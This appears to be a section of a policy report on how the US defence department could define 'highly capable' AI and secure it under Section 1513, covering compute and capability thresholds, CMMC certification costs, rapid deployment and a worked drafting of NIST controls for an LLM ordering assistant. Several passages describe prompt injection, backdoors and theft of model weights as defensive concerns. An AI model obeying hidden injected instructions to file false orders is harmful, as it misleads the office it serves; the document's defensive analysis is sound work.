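A contractor that may have to vet its staff, rebuild its server rooms and order special chips needs to know early whether its model justifies the expense. Section 1513 singles out "highly capable" systems without defining them, so the department has to draw the line itself. Officials could choose systems by:

- the computing power that went into training;
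- measured ability at dangerous tasks, such as helping someone build a weapon;
- the harm that would follow if someone stole or altered the system;
- the interest that attackers show in it;
- the mission it serves.

The statute covers ability and attackers' interest in its priority rule, (a)(5)(A), and harm in paragraph (a)(3), which in AGORA's copy requires security "proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks" of theft or tampering. Congress did not mention computing power or set a score for ability. A system's mission matters only indirectly, because tampering does more damage when something important depends on the system.

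Congress did use a number in section 1533 of the same Act, which covers assessing the department's AI models. The section defines a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year, and excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A popular tool for drafting emails would count as major, but a model that 60 intelligence analysts use to plan operations would not.

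Section 1535 directs the department to prepare for artificial general intelligence but leaves that term undefined too. According to the legal and security site Lawfare, an earlier version of the bill described systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", which would also have been hard for an assessor to apply.

### Counting the computation

Current laws mostly rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

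The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a copy of the law as of July 2026. A developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria, which include the number of weights and the size and quality of the training data.

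The compute threshold in US state law is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and imposes more duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York adopted the same figures in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that mirrors the other two, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

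Defining these systems by training compute has practical advantages. Under California's law, a good definition lets developers tell before training whether it covers them, is simple to apply, and lets outsiders verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria and reasonably well on the third. Knowing before training is especially valuable for security, because a thief can copy a model's weights before anyone has tested what the model can do.

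But a compute threshold can miss capable models, because distillation lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the March amendments removed that provision. The revenue test would suit the department even less, because a small contractor can hold a very sensitive model.

A badly placed threshold also does less harm in these state laws than it would in the department's top tier. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes the three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company covered unnecessarily by these laws has to publish some extra documents, whereas under Section 1513 it might have to move its servers into a shielded building.

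The department's choice of definition could affect rules beyond defence. From January 2027, California officials must review the state's definitions every year and align them with a federal definition where that fits the state law's purposes. A definition in the defence contract rules might qualify if the department wrote it with catastrophic risks in mind.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Any fixed line becomes outdated as AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that the price of a given score falls about 13-fold a year, so that after *t* years:

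price = starting price ÷ 13^*t*

Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a yearly fall of only 3.23-fold on one mathematics test, and other research that found falls of up to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. The table shows the future cost of a batch of work that costs $1,000 today.

| Years from now | Price at 13-fold a year | Price at 3.23-fold a year |
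|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77 | $310 |
| 2 | $5.92 | $96 |
| 3 | $0.46 | $30 |

If the department had defined "highly capable" in January 2025 as a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the top tier would soon have included one of the cheapest models on the market. OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents.

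Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later. An authorization to operate can last three years, which is far too long to leave a threshold unchanged. At the average rate, the price would fall about 2,200-fold in that time, compared with 13-fold between yearly reviews.

However, a model that can find serious flaws in power-station software is at least as worrying at a cent a question as at a dollar. The case for guarding its weights weakens only when an attacker can get the same ability elsewhere. A falling price is therefore a good reason to review a model's status, but not enough to change it.

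Roodman and Bye measured the price of using models, so their figure cannot be applied directly to a threshold based on training compute. Such a threshold becomes outdated as training budgets grow, because unremarkable models begin to cross it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were about to pass the EU's threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although the law requires an update when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

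Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell tenfold, a model trained with 10^25 operations could do what once took 10^26, and the state laws would not cover it. Estimates of how long that takes differ. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a rate at which developers catching up with the leaders would achieve a tenfold reduction in about seven months, but a commenter called that rate too high.

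France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. A higher threshold would exempt the unremarkable models, but also more of the efficient ones.

A relative definition would not need updating, but a model's status would then depend on its competitors. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses an industry body's definition, under which frontier systems "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excludes every existing model. Even a looser version, such as "the five most capable models", would drop a dangerous model from the list because a competitor released a better one. Contractors also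 couldn't plan a building around a ranking that changes every few months.

### Tying security to what a model can do

Some AI companies decide how much protection a model needs by testing it. Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic required its ASL-3 standard, which includes protection against theft by non-state attackers, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Another threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, and said these would need more than ASL-3.

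The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 applied these conditions to storing a model as well as releasing it. The department's rules should also cover storage, because an unreleased model on a company's servers is as easy to steal as a released one.

This approach is closer to Section 1513 than a compute threshold is, but it depends on the tests. Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy in February, and AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review* reports that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about how to measure its thresholds. The tests also partly measure the wrong thing for the department's purposes. A foreign state with its own weapons scientists has little use for a model that helps amateurs, and would gain more from one that finds software flaws or speeds up AI research.

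A company that writes its own thresholds can also change the security requirements they trigger. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision may have been minor, as Anthropic said, but a defence contractor should not be able to change which attackers it has promised to stop.

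### The tests on four systems

Officials would have to use judgement to assess the harm a system could do, attackers' interest in it and its mission. To assess harm, they would describe what a thief could do with the weights and what a saboteur could do by changing them. To assess attackers' interest, they would look at intelligence reports and past attempted attacks. Mission is the easiest to establish, since the department knows what it uses a system for.

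| Test | Frontier model on the vendor's network | Same model on a classified network | Small target-recognition model trained on secret data | Two-year-old frontier model that free ones now match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Strictest rules | Strictest rules | Ordinary rules | Strictest rules, if it passed the line when new |
| Dangerous ability | Strictest rules | Strictest rules | Ordinary rules | Strictest rules, unless the test compares it with free models |
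| Harm if stolen or altered | Strictest rules | Strictest rules | Strictest rules | Little harm from theft; harm from alteration depends on its job |
| Attackers' interest | Strictest rules | Strictest rules | Strictest rules, mainly because of foreign militaries | Probably ordinary rules |
| Mission | Depends on the task | Strictest rules | Strictest rules | Depends on the task |

The first two columns describe the same weights, so stealing either copy would give a thief the same model. If an office used the vendor's copy only to draft routine letters, the mission test would leave that copy under ordinary rules while guards and locked doors protected the other. The rules should therefore treat theft as equally serious wherever the weights are. The harm from alteration, however, depends on the task, because a corrupted model does more damage summarizing intelligence than drafting letters.

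The target-recognition model falls far below any compute threshold, and it cannot help anyone build a weapon. But an enemy who stole it could work out which vehicles it misses and paint its own vehicles to match. The model would still be protected if it were left out of the "highly capable" group, because its training data is secret and its use in a weapon makes it part of a national security system. The department can reserve the label for powerful general models, as long as contractors understand that other systems can face equally strict rules for other reasons.

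A threshold based on training compute would keep an old frontier model in the top tier forever, since its training compute never falls. Yet Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If free models match a two-year-old model, the department could therefore treat it much like a public one, relaxing the rules on theft but keeping those on tampering.

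The rules on theft of an old model should be relaxed only after two checks. The first is whether a free model matches it on dangerous tasks, such as those in hacking and biology, because a free model may match the old one's average score but be much worse at these. The second is whether the vendor has trained the old model further on government data. If it has, the rules on theft should stay.

An apparent lack of interest from attackers is the least reliable reason to relax a rule, because threat reports arrive late and their absence may only mean that nobody noticed an attack. Threat reports are also often classified, so a contractor might be unable to see why the department placed its model in the top tier, or to dispute the decision.

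### Whether sensitivity ratings already do this job

A sceptic could say that the department does not need to define "highly capable", because an official can already trigger stricter controls by giving a model a high rating for confidentiality. The same method works for missile designs and encryption keys without a special legal category for either.

The usual reply is that these ratings depend on the information a system handles, not on what the system can do. For example, an office might run a frontier model on its own servers to answer questions about annual leave. The questions and answers are almost harmless, so an official who looked only at them would choose low ratings. But a thief who copied the model's weights would have a very capable hacking tool.

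Ee and colleagues make a related distinction between attacks on a model and attacks that use one. Security officers are much more used to asking what an attacker could do to a system than how the attacker could use it afterwards.

The reply is right about officials' habit, but the existing method can also cover weights. Weights are information, so an official can rate them by what a thief could do with them. The department could keep the existing scale and add a sentence or two telling officials to do this.

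Another weakness of the scale is that it stops at "high". That rating describes the size of the harm, so it does not separate a system that criminals might attack from one that a foreign state would spend years attacking. Many ordinary systems deserve a high rating, and the department could not afford to give them all the protection that RAND or the SL5 Task Force describes. The ratings can show that a model needs strong protection, but the department needs another way to identify the few models that need the strongest.

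It could do this by giving each test the job it does best:

1. A compute line, which the department reviews every year, tells a developer before training that it must protect the weights and prepare for an assessment. The department can also call in a smaller model, as the European Commission can.
2. The assessment measures dangerous abilities and asks what a thief would gain that free models do not already offer. The answer sets the level of protection against theft for every copy.
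3. A separate judgement about alteration takes account of each copy's mission.
4. Threat reports can raise either level but cannot lower it.
5. The department repeats the assessment each year, and sooner if a free model catches up.

Only the compute threshold and the tests for dangerous capabilities are specific to AI. An official could ask the other questions about the source code of a missile's guidance system, and the answers would often be the same as for an AI system.

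## Cost, speed and how compliance is checked

Even if the department applies its strictest rules to the right systems, contractors have to pay to follow them, and someone has to check that they have done so. Requirements specific to AI add to the cost of both, because firms have to learn them and assessors need skills beyond those used to check passwords and patches. But a test written for AI models can also prevent arguments over what a general rule means, and the department does not have to apply it to software that would not benefit.

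The department had trouble enforcing even its general rules for contractors in 2026, which affects how much it can realistically add for AI.

### The suspension of CMMC's second phase

In its first phase, which began in November 2025, CMMC relied on contractors to assess themselves. The next phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required many firms that handle controlled unclassified information to get a certificate from an accredited outside assessor. On 13 July 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, suspended that phase and all later milestones (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Contractors still had to protect the government's data, and in the meantime the department would check compliance with SP 800-171 through self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments.

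A Pentagon task force reviewing CMMC had 60 days to recommend reforms. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that the task force included officials from the department, the Small Business Administration and the White House. The department also asked for public comments, including on how it could give firms credit for commercial security products.

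It received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying that more than half of respondents supported the pause. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

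### What certification costs

Published estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives the department's own figures. *SBA Commends DoW CMMC Suspension*, a summary by the law firm PilieroMazza, gives the SBA's.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| One assessment, depending on its type | $4,042 to $117,768 | The department, in 2021 |
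| A practice assessment at Level 2 | $40,000 | A contractor quoted by ExecutiveGov |
| Certification of a small firm that may assess itself | About $388,600 | SBA |
| Certification of a small firm that needs an outside assessor | Nearly $593,800 | SBA |

The SBA's figures are so much higher that they probably include preparation, such as new equipment and consultants, as well as the assessment. The two figures differ by $205,200, about a third of the larger one. If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, a firm that doesn't need an outside assessor saves about a third of the total but still pays the rest to meet the requirements and document its work.

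None of these estimates reliably shows what firms have spent. The SBA's Office of Advocacy had told the department that its estimates were too low. But in February 2026 the office was still asking small businesses what certification had cost them (*Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program Small Business Impacts*, 2026).

Assessors were also scarce. As of December 2025, the scheme had 92 authorized assessment companies and 633 certified assessors, while the department relies on about 200,000 firms. If 40,000 of those firms needed an outside assessment every three years, each assessment company would have to complete about 145 a year. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. In July, Davies said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model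 Certification Requirements*).

This favours shared requirements, because an assessor who can check a general control for a radar company can check it for an AI company too. Few of the 633 assessors are likely to know how to attack a language model or trace poisoned training data. The department would have to train some of them or hire specialists before it could enforce AI-specific components widely.

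### Whether the pause was a good idea

Supporters of the pause argue that the scheme was driving away firms the department needs. SBA (2026) said that many firms had left defence work or considered leaving. Michael Duffey, the department's head of acquisition, argued the same about startups and manufacturers new to defence, which may include the small AI companies that Section 1513 would cover. The majority support among respondents is weaker evidence, because they chose to respond and many work for firms that would have paid for certification.

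Katie Arrington, who led the creation of CMMC and later performed the duties of the Pentagon's chief information officer, opposes any loosening of the standard. In Defense One's *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, she argues that the department created CMMC because self-assessment had failed. Contractors could promise to follow the rules without anyone checking, and foreign attackers took advantage.

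Some evidence supports her account. The department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently follow the rules for protecting controlled unclassified information. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, called independent, in-person audits a "fundamental necessity". The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the task force that nothing can replace outside checks, although it has an interest in keeping them.

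The two sides partly agree. Arrington accepts that the department sometimes applies the scheme to the wrong firms because officials label information inconsistently. Two subcontractors doing almost the same work can face very different assessments. Respondents to the department made a similar complaint, and The Cyber AB supports cutting duplicate paperwork. Labelling information more consistently could therefore reduce costs without lowering the standard.

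Some AI assets would be easier to label than others. A file of model weights is easy to identify, so two officials should usually agree that a contractor holds one. They could disagree much more about which research notes reveal a valuable training method.

### What the pause means for Section 1513

Congress told the department to build its AI framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of existing programmes such as CMMC. The department can still add requirements to CMMC, but the pause removes the outside checks that would have made contractors take those requirements seriously.

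Self-assessment is least reliable when a rule needs interpretation. A firm that had to test its software for flaws might scan only the code around a model and honestly report that it had complied. Without an outside assessor, who might object, nobody would see the mistake. The pause therefore strengthens the case for AI-specific explanations of the rules and AI-specific tests with a clear result, though it also makes new requirements politically harder to add.

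The department's interim checks use the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. CMMC's top tier adds 24 requirements to defend against sophisticated attackers, but these were due in a later phase. The suspension of future milestones appears to cover that phase, which would leave the department with no working top tier to extend to AI.

The department could check the most capable systems without waiting for more private assessors. CMMC is already designed to have government staff assess firms at its highest level, and only a few companies develop frontier models, so a small government team with AI specialists could examine those companies directly. Other AI contractors could follow general requirements until the department decides the future of outside certification.

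The review could also make CMMC a better fit for AI. Harper reports that Davies told a cybersecurity conference in September that CMMC focuses on data and does nothing to keep a manufacturing line running during an attack. CMMC's scope is also too narrow for AI models, so the department could widen it once to cover both factories and AI systems.

A certificate that applies only to AI would meet more resistance. In June, President Trump signed an order on AI-enabled cyber defence that rejected a new licensing regime for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner. A security condition in a defence contract is not a licence to develop AI, but a company that depended entirely on that contract might see little difference.

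### Thirty days for a new model

While the department was reconsidering how to check contractors, it was trying to adopt AI much faster. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), issued on 9 January, Hegseth directed the department's chief AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion", so a vendor that cannot deliver updates quickly may lose the contract.

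Authorization usually takes much longer. Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, that all three services routinely need three to six months or more. If a vendor replaced its model every four months and authorization took five, each model would be out of date before the office could use it.

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements". The board cannot waive Section 1513, because it is statutory. But Congress left most of the detailed controls to the department, so the board might be able to waive a particular test or time limit. A control in the department's formal contract regulations would probably be harder to waive than one in an internal policy.

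Courtney points out that the board deals with obstacles only after they arise and does not create a faster route for the next model. GAO raised a related concern about CMMC, where leaders could issue waivers if the scheme ran into trouble. It warned that waivers would not fix the underlying problems and, if frequent, could defeat the purpose of checking firms.

The strategy's best-known argument for speed is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is about whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so this sentence does not directly address theft by a foreign state. Theft would also undermine the strategy's aim, because the department would lose the advantage it had hurried to gain.

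The House's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would put the 30-day goal into law, but with more attention to security. Under the proposal from the House Armed Services Committee, the department would set up a rapid deployment framework for central platforms that serve several of its organizations. It would have to:

- test models with deliberate attacks and review their supply chains;
- reuse evidence from earlier authorizations, and let models rely on controls that the platform already provides;
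- monitor systems continuously;
- keep a register of each model's versions, performance and security status.

The department would also have to integrate the new process with the Section 1513 framework, so fast deployments would still be subject to AI security rules. Thirty days is an objective, and a model would not be approved automatically if the process took longer. The proposal would not cover a model built into a single weapon system.

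Much of the work does not have to fit into those 30 days, because a vendor usually keeps its next model on the same network as its present one. Assessors can check that network's locks, accounts and traffic limits before the release, and they need the finished model only to test its behaviour. The 30-day target is therefore more likely to compromise thorough testing against prompt injection and backdoors than protection against theft.

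### Three ways to check compliance

The department mostly uses certification at fixed intervals, but it wants to rely more on continuous monitoring and on evidence other offices have already collected. These methods work differently for ordinary software, which developers patch, than for AI models, which they often replace entirely.

| Method | Patched software | Replaced models |
|---|---|---|
| Certification at fixed intervals | Remains useful if the firm keeps following the same processes | Remains useful for the network that holds the weights, but not for the behaviour of a new model |
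| Continuous monitoring | Compares installed versions with lists of known flaws | Detects altered files and unusual activity, but may miss an inactive backdoor |
| Reuse of evidence | Works well if the version and settings match | Works for records of the model's origin, but attack tests may need repeating |

#### Certification at fixed intervals

Under CMMC, a certificate from an outside assessor lasts three years, but the firm must confirm each year that it still complies. Davies criticizes such "point-in-time" checks because a firm's security can change the day after an assessor leaves. In MeriTalk's *DoD Seeks Industry Feedback on RMF Overhaul*, Rob Vietmeyer, the department's chief software officer, similarly criticized the process for authorizing the department's own systems as "paper-driven".

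For ordinary software, a certificate can still show that a firm has a good process for installing patches. But if an AI vendor replaces its model every four months, a company could use nine models during one three-year certificate. The assessor's findings about locked doors and staff accounts might hold for all nine, but a test of the first model would provide little evidence about the ninth.

#### Continuous monitoring

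Monitoring suits requirements that a computer can check, such as whether a server has the latest patch or a file's fingerprint has changed. For a model, the department could also repeat a set of attacks every week and record how many succeed. This would reveal a sudden change after an update, but testers would still need to devise new attacks, because a fixed set misses attacks that adaptive attackers find.

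Monitoring a contractor also requires access to its records. A frontier developer may not want to send the government a constant stream of data from a network that serves other customers. The department could limit the stream to a few results, such as failed integrity checks and alerts about outgoing traffic, and inspect the full records only after an alarm.

#### Reuse of another office's evidence

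Reuse could save the most time. According to Courtney, one service's certification of a model currently carries no presumptive weight with another. If the Navy wanted to adapt the Air Force's engine-failure prediction model for its ships' turbines, its testers would start again and would not have to read the Air Force's results.

Some new testing would be justified, because turbines differ from aircraft engines. But if the weights are identical, the Navy could accept the Air Force's evidence about where the model came from and whether anyone has altered it. Courtney proposes a standard file that accompanies each model and includes its training history, software components and attack-test results.

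Attack tests are harder to reuse because their results depend on what the model can access. Suppose the Air Force tested a model that could only read maintenance reports, and the Navy then let the same model order parts as well. A hidden instruction that produced a misleading summary in the Air Force's system could cause a false order in the Navy's. The Navy would have to repeat the attack tests, but not the review of the model's origin.

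Courtney would also vary the amount of checking with the use of the model:

| Use | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Office tasks, such as chatbots and document summaries | Automated certification within 72 hours |
| Support for missions, such as logistics and intelligence analysis | A 15-day review that draws on another service's certification |
| Weapons, targeting and other safety-critical systems | A full assessment under joint authority |

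This would make the 30-day target much more realistic for most systems. But it sorts models by their use, which is a poor guide to how much damage their theft would cause. The 72-hour check would be acceptable for an office chatbot that runs on a frontier model only if someone had already assessed separately how well the model's weights are protected. Courtney gives no cost estimates and acknowledges that the services may resist giving up their authority to certify systems.

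### A frontier laboratory and a small supplier

The same requirement can be a minor expense for one AI contractor and a severe one for another. The SBA's estimate of $593,800 would be about 12% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $5 million and 0.01% for a laboratory that earns $5 billion. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers, so the typical supplier is closer to the $5 million firm.

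The stricter rules are the laboratory's main burden. Isolated networks and slower access to weights could delay its research, and assessors would need to see systems it normally keeps secret. It can afford specialists for AI-specific text, and may prefer precise wording to a long dispute about how a general rule applies. Delay could matter more to it than the price of certification, particularly if its competitors do not sell to the department.

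A small supplier might have two engineers who adapt a public model to recognize damaged aircraft parts. It would struggle to hire someone to design new attacks or interpret several sets of rules. It could rent space on a cloud platform that the department has already authorized and rely on the platform's controls for servers, encryption and logs. The supplier would then mainly have to show that it had handled its own training data and model safely.

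Shared rules also suit small firms better because support for meeting them already exists. The department's free Project Spectrum service had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025, and the NSA offers contractors free security services that help with some CMMC requirements. Firms could use this help to meet general requirements from the first day, whereas the department would have to develop advice and training for new AI-specific ones. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the universities' technology association also asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts.

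The department's own contracting staff need training as well. Officials who run CMMC hoped about 113,000 people would take its introductory online course within a year of the scheme's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 had done so. More may have finished it since, but staff still learning CMMC are poorly placed to explain a second scheme to small suppliers.

These differences do not require two sets of rules. The department could impose the most expensive AI-specific requirements only on firms that hold the weights of highly capable models or can change them. It could also pay a shared centre to test small suppliers' models, so that each firm would not need its own team of attackers.

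### What data would settle the dispute

Added security is worth the delay if:

reduction in the yearly chance of a loss × harm from that loss > yearly cost of the control + days of delay per year × value of each day

Suppose a control costs $1 million a year and delays three new models by 20 days each. If each day of delay costs the office $50,000 per model, the delays cost $3 million and the total is $4 million. To justify that cost for a model whose theft would do $2 billion of harm, the control would need to cut the yearly chance of theft by 0.2 percentage points. For a system whose loss would cost $10 million, it would need to cut the chance by 40 percentage points, which is hardly plausible.

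These numbers are invented, and the department does not seem to have published real ones for any AI control. It could measure the costs fairly easily by asking firms to record their spending on equipment, paperwork and assessment separately for each requirement. To estimate how much a delay matters, an office could give the old and new models the same real tasks and compare the results. If the new model's results were barely better, waiting another month for a security test would do little harm.

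The security gain is harder to measure. Comparing break-ins at certified and uncertified firms would be misleading, because firms that sought certification early may already have been more careful. The department could instead pick firms at random for some of its government-led assessments and compare the findings with the firms' own reports. A large gap would support Arrington's case for outside checks, while a small one would be a reason to let more firms assess themselves.

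Testers could check an AI-specific component by attacking two copies of the same system, one with only general controls and the other with the component added. This would work well for defences against prompt injection, because testers can make thousands of attempts. Theft by a foreign state is too rare for a similar comparison, so the department would have to rely on mock attacks by skilled teams and on intelligence about real attacks.

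Current plans would collect only part of this information. Hegseth's strategy calls for measures of speed, use and effect on missions, but its unclassified text calls for none of security. The House bill would require the department to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update AI systems, and to report each year on progress towards the 30-day goal. If those reports also listed the faults each check found, officials could tell whether a ten-day test regularly stopped dangerous models or only delayed sound ones.

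## Drafting one set of requirements for two systems

The systems and figures in this example are invented. Clerks on a defence network order spare parts by filling in a form in an application. An assistant built on a large language model reads maintenance reports and suppliers' emails, then files orders through the same application. The model runs on the department's own servers. Its weights take up one terabyte and are not public.

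A drafter has to write eight requirements that cover both systems. At first, the requirements apply only to what runs on the defence network, not to the vendors' own computers.

### Five questions

The drafter asks the same questions about each requirement:

1. What asset and attack does the requirement address? If the two systems face different attacks, the drafter splits the requirement and treats each part separately.
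2. Does an existing control already state the outcome? Only the control's own text counts, because NIST's explanations do not bind anyone.
3. Will the same parameter do for both systems?
4. Can an assessor check both systems with the same kind of evidence?
5. If new text is needed, would it also help software without AI? If so, it belongs in the general rules.

A requirement is shared if the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are all yes. It is tailored if a control states the outcome but the parameter or the evidence must differ. If no control states the outcome, the drafter writes new text and uses question 5 to decide whether it becomes a general rule or an AI-specific component.

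Questions 1 and 4 fill gaps in the form that NIST proposed for its AI overlays. Each entry on that form lists the relevant attacks, the stages of the model's lifecycle and the changes to the control. The form has no field for the asset or for the evidence an assessor should collect.

The control texts come from release 5.1 of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Each control has a code, such as AC-3 for access enforcement, and a number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds a more specific duty. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page the agency still updates, lists the changes in release 5.2.0 of August 2025. They include a new enhancement on patching but do not affect the three texts the drafter adapts here.

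### Requirements that both systems can share

File integrity is the simplest case. An attacker might replace the application's program or the model's weights, and SI-7(6) requires cryptographic checks for unauthorized changes to "software, firmware, and information". SI-7(1) has blanks for which files to check and when, and the drafter can write "at startup and once a day" for both systems. At one gigabyte per second, checking the weights would take about 17 minutes, a manageable delay at restart. For either system, an assessor can change one byte in a test copy and see whether the check raises an alarm.

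Supplier vetting is also the same for both systems. SR-6 requires organizations to review the risks from their suppliers at an interval they choose. NIST says a review includes foreign ownership and how well the supplier assesses its own suppliers. An annual review of ownership records and subcontractors would suit both vendors.

Two-person approval for copying sensitive assets needs slightly more work. The assets are the weights and the parts application's order history, which could show an enemy which vehicles keep breaking down. The text of AC-3(2) is "Enforce dual authorization for", followed by a blank for the actions that the organization chooses. The drafter fills in the blank and adds two sentences:

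> Enforce dual authorization for copying or exporting any designated asset. Both approvers must be people. If a program makes routine copies between approved locations, two people must approve the program and each later change to it.

The added sentences raise question 5. The first stops both the assistant and ordinary scripts from approving a copy. The second lets the model's servers reload the weights after a restart at night and lets the parts application make its nightly backup. Both sentences help ordinary software, so they go into the general rules and the requirement stays shared. An assessor can try to export a test file with one approval, confirm that the system refuses, and then compare the log of copies with the record of approvals.

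None of the priority lists in the DoD guide to tailoring controls for AI includes AC-3(2) or SC-7(10), the enhancement on preventing data theft. A system may still get either from its CNSSI 1253 baseline, but a drafter who worked only from the guide would miss two of the most useful controls against the theft of weights.

### Requirements that need different values or tests

#### Login and access

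Staff use the same accounts for both systems, so the ordinary login and access rules apply unchanged. The assistant also has its own account for filing orders. AC-2(11) lets an organization set conditions on the use of particular accounts. NIST's examples concern when and for how long someone may use an account, but the control's wording allows other limits.

The drafter lets the assistant order parts only for the unit whose report it is reading, for up to $2,000 an order, and shipped only to addresses already on file. A clerk might have a limit of $20,000. The parts application enforces these limits in ordinary code, so they hold even if a hidden instruction takes over the model. The requirement's wording and test are the same for both accounts, but the values differ, so this part is tailored.

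#### Patching

SI-2, the control on correcting flaws, also requires organizations to install security updates within a period they choose. The drafter sets 30 days, which works for the parts application and for the ordinary code around the model.

Patching the model itself is harder because a new version can fix some weaknesses and introduce others. In its list for systems in use, DoD marks two patching enhancements as priorities only for models: automatic updates and the removal of previous versions. An automatic update might put an untested model into service, and deleting the old version would leave the office with no fallback if the new one proved easier to hijack. The same list calls for keeping previous configurations, so the office would have to decide which old files to keep.

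The drafter therefore gives the office 30 days to test a new model and decide whether to install it, and requires the office to keep the old version until the new one passes.

#### Retesting after an update

CM-4(2) requires organizations to check after a change that the affected controls still work and produce the desired outcome. If the parts vendor rewrites its delivery address page, its engineers can trace which controls depend on that code and retest them.

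Nobody can trace the effects of a new model in this way, so the drafter adds a rule that replacing a model counts as affecting every control that relies on the model's behaviour. The evidence also differs, because testing the model produces a success rate instead of a pass or fail.

CM-4(1) calls for testing changes in a separate environment first. For the assistant, this means putting another copy of the weights on the test servers. The two-person approval rule and the limit on outgoing data have to cover those servers too, or a thief would target them instead.

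#### Outbound-traffic limits

SC-7(10) requires organizations to "prevent the exfiltration of information" and to run exfiltration tests. Its only blank is for how often to test, so it has nowhere to put a limit on outgoing data. The drafter adds one:

> Prevent the exfiltration of information. Either isolate each designated asset or limit outgoing data so that copying the asset's smallest useful version takes longer than detecting and stopping the theft. Run exfiltration tests every six months. For a model, calculate the copying time from the smallest compressed version that could still work, and apply a single limit across all the servers that hold the weights.

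The main text would protect any asset, large or small, so under question 5 it belongs in the general rules. Only the last sentence is specific to AI, and the department would have to make that sentence binding in the contract.

The two systems need different limits on outbound data rates. Suppose the security team needs two days to detect and stop a theft. At 1 megabit per second, a compressed copy of the model would take about 13 days to leave, by the earlier estimate. A 2-gigabyte copy of the order history would take less than four and a half hours, so the ordinary application is harder to protect in this case. To prevent a thief from copying the order history within two days, the office would have to limit the application's servers to about 93 kilobits per second or isolate the database.

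### The requirement that needs AI-specific text

Input checking covers two different attacks, so the drafter splits it. The first is a false or malformed entry in the order form. SI-10 requires systems to check that inputs are valid, and NIST gives the example of a field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects "387" and "abc". The parts application can apply the same check whether a clerk or the assistant fills in the form, and would reject an order for 90,000 tyres from either, so both systems can share this part of the requirement.

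The other attack is prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a document that the assistant reads. SI-10(6) seems to cover it, since its whole text is "Prevent untrusted data injections." The parts application can comply by sending commands and data to its database separately. Prompt injection has no such fix, so a contractor could not honestly promise to "prevent" it.

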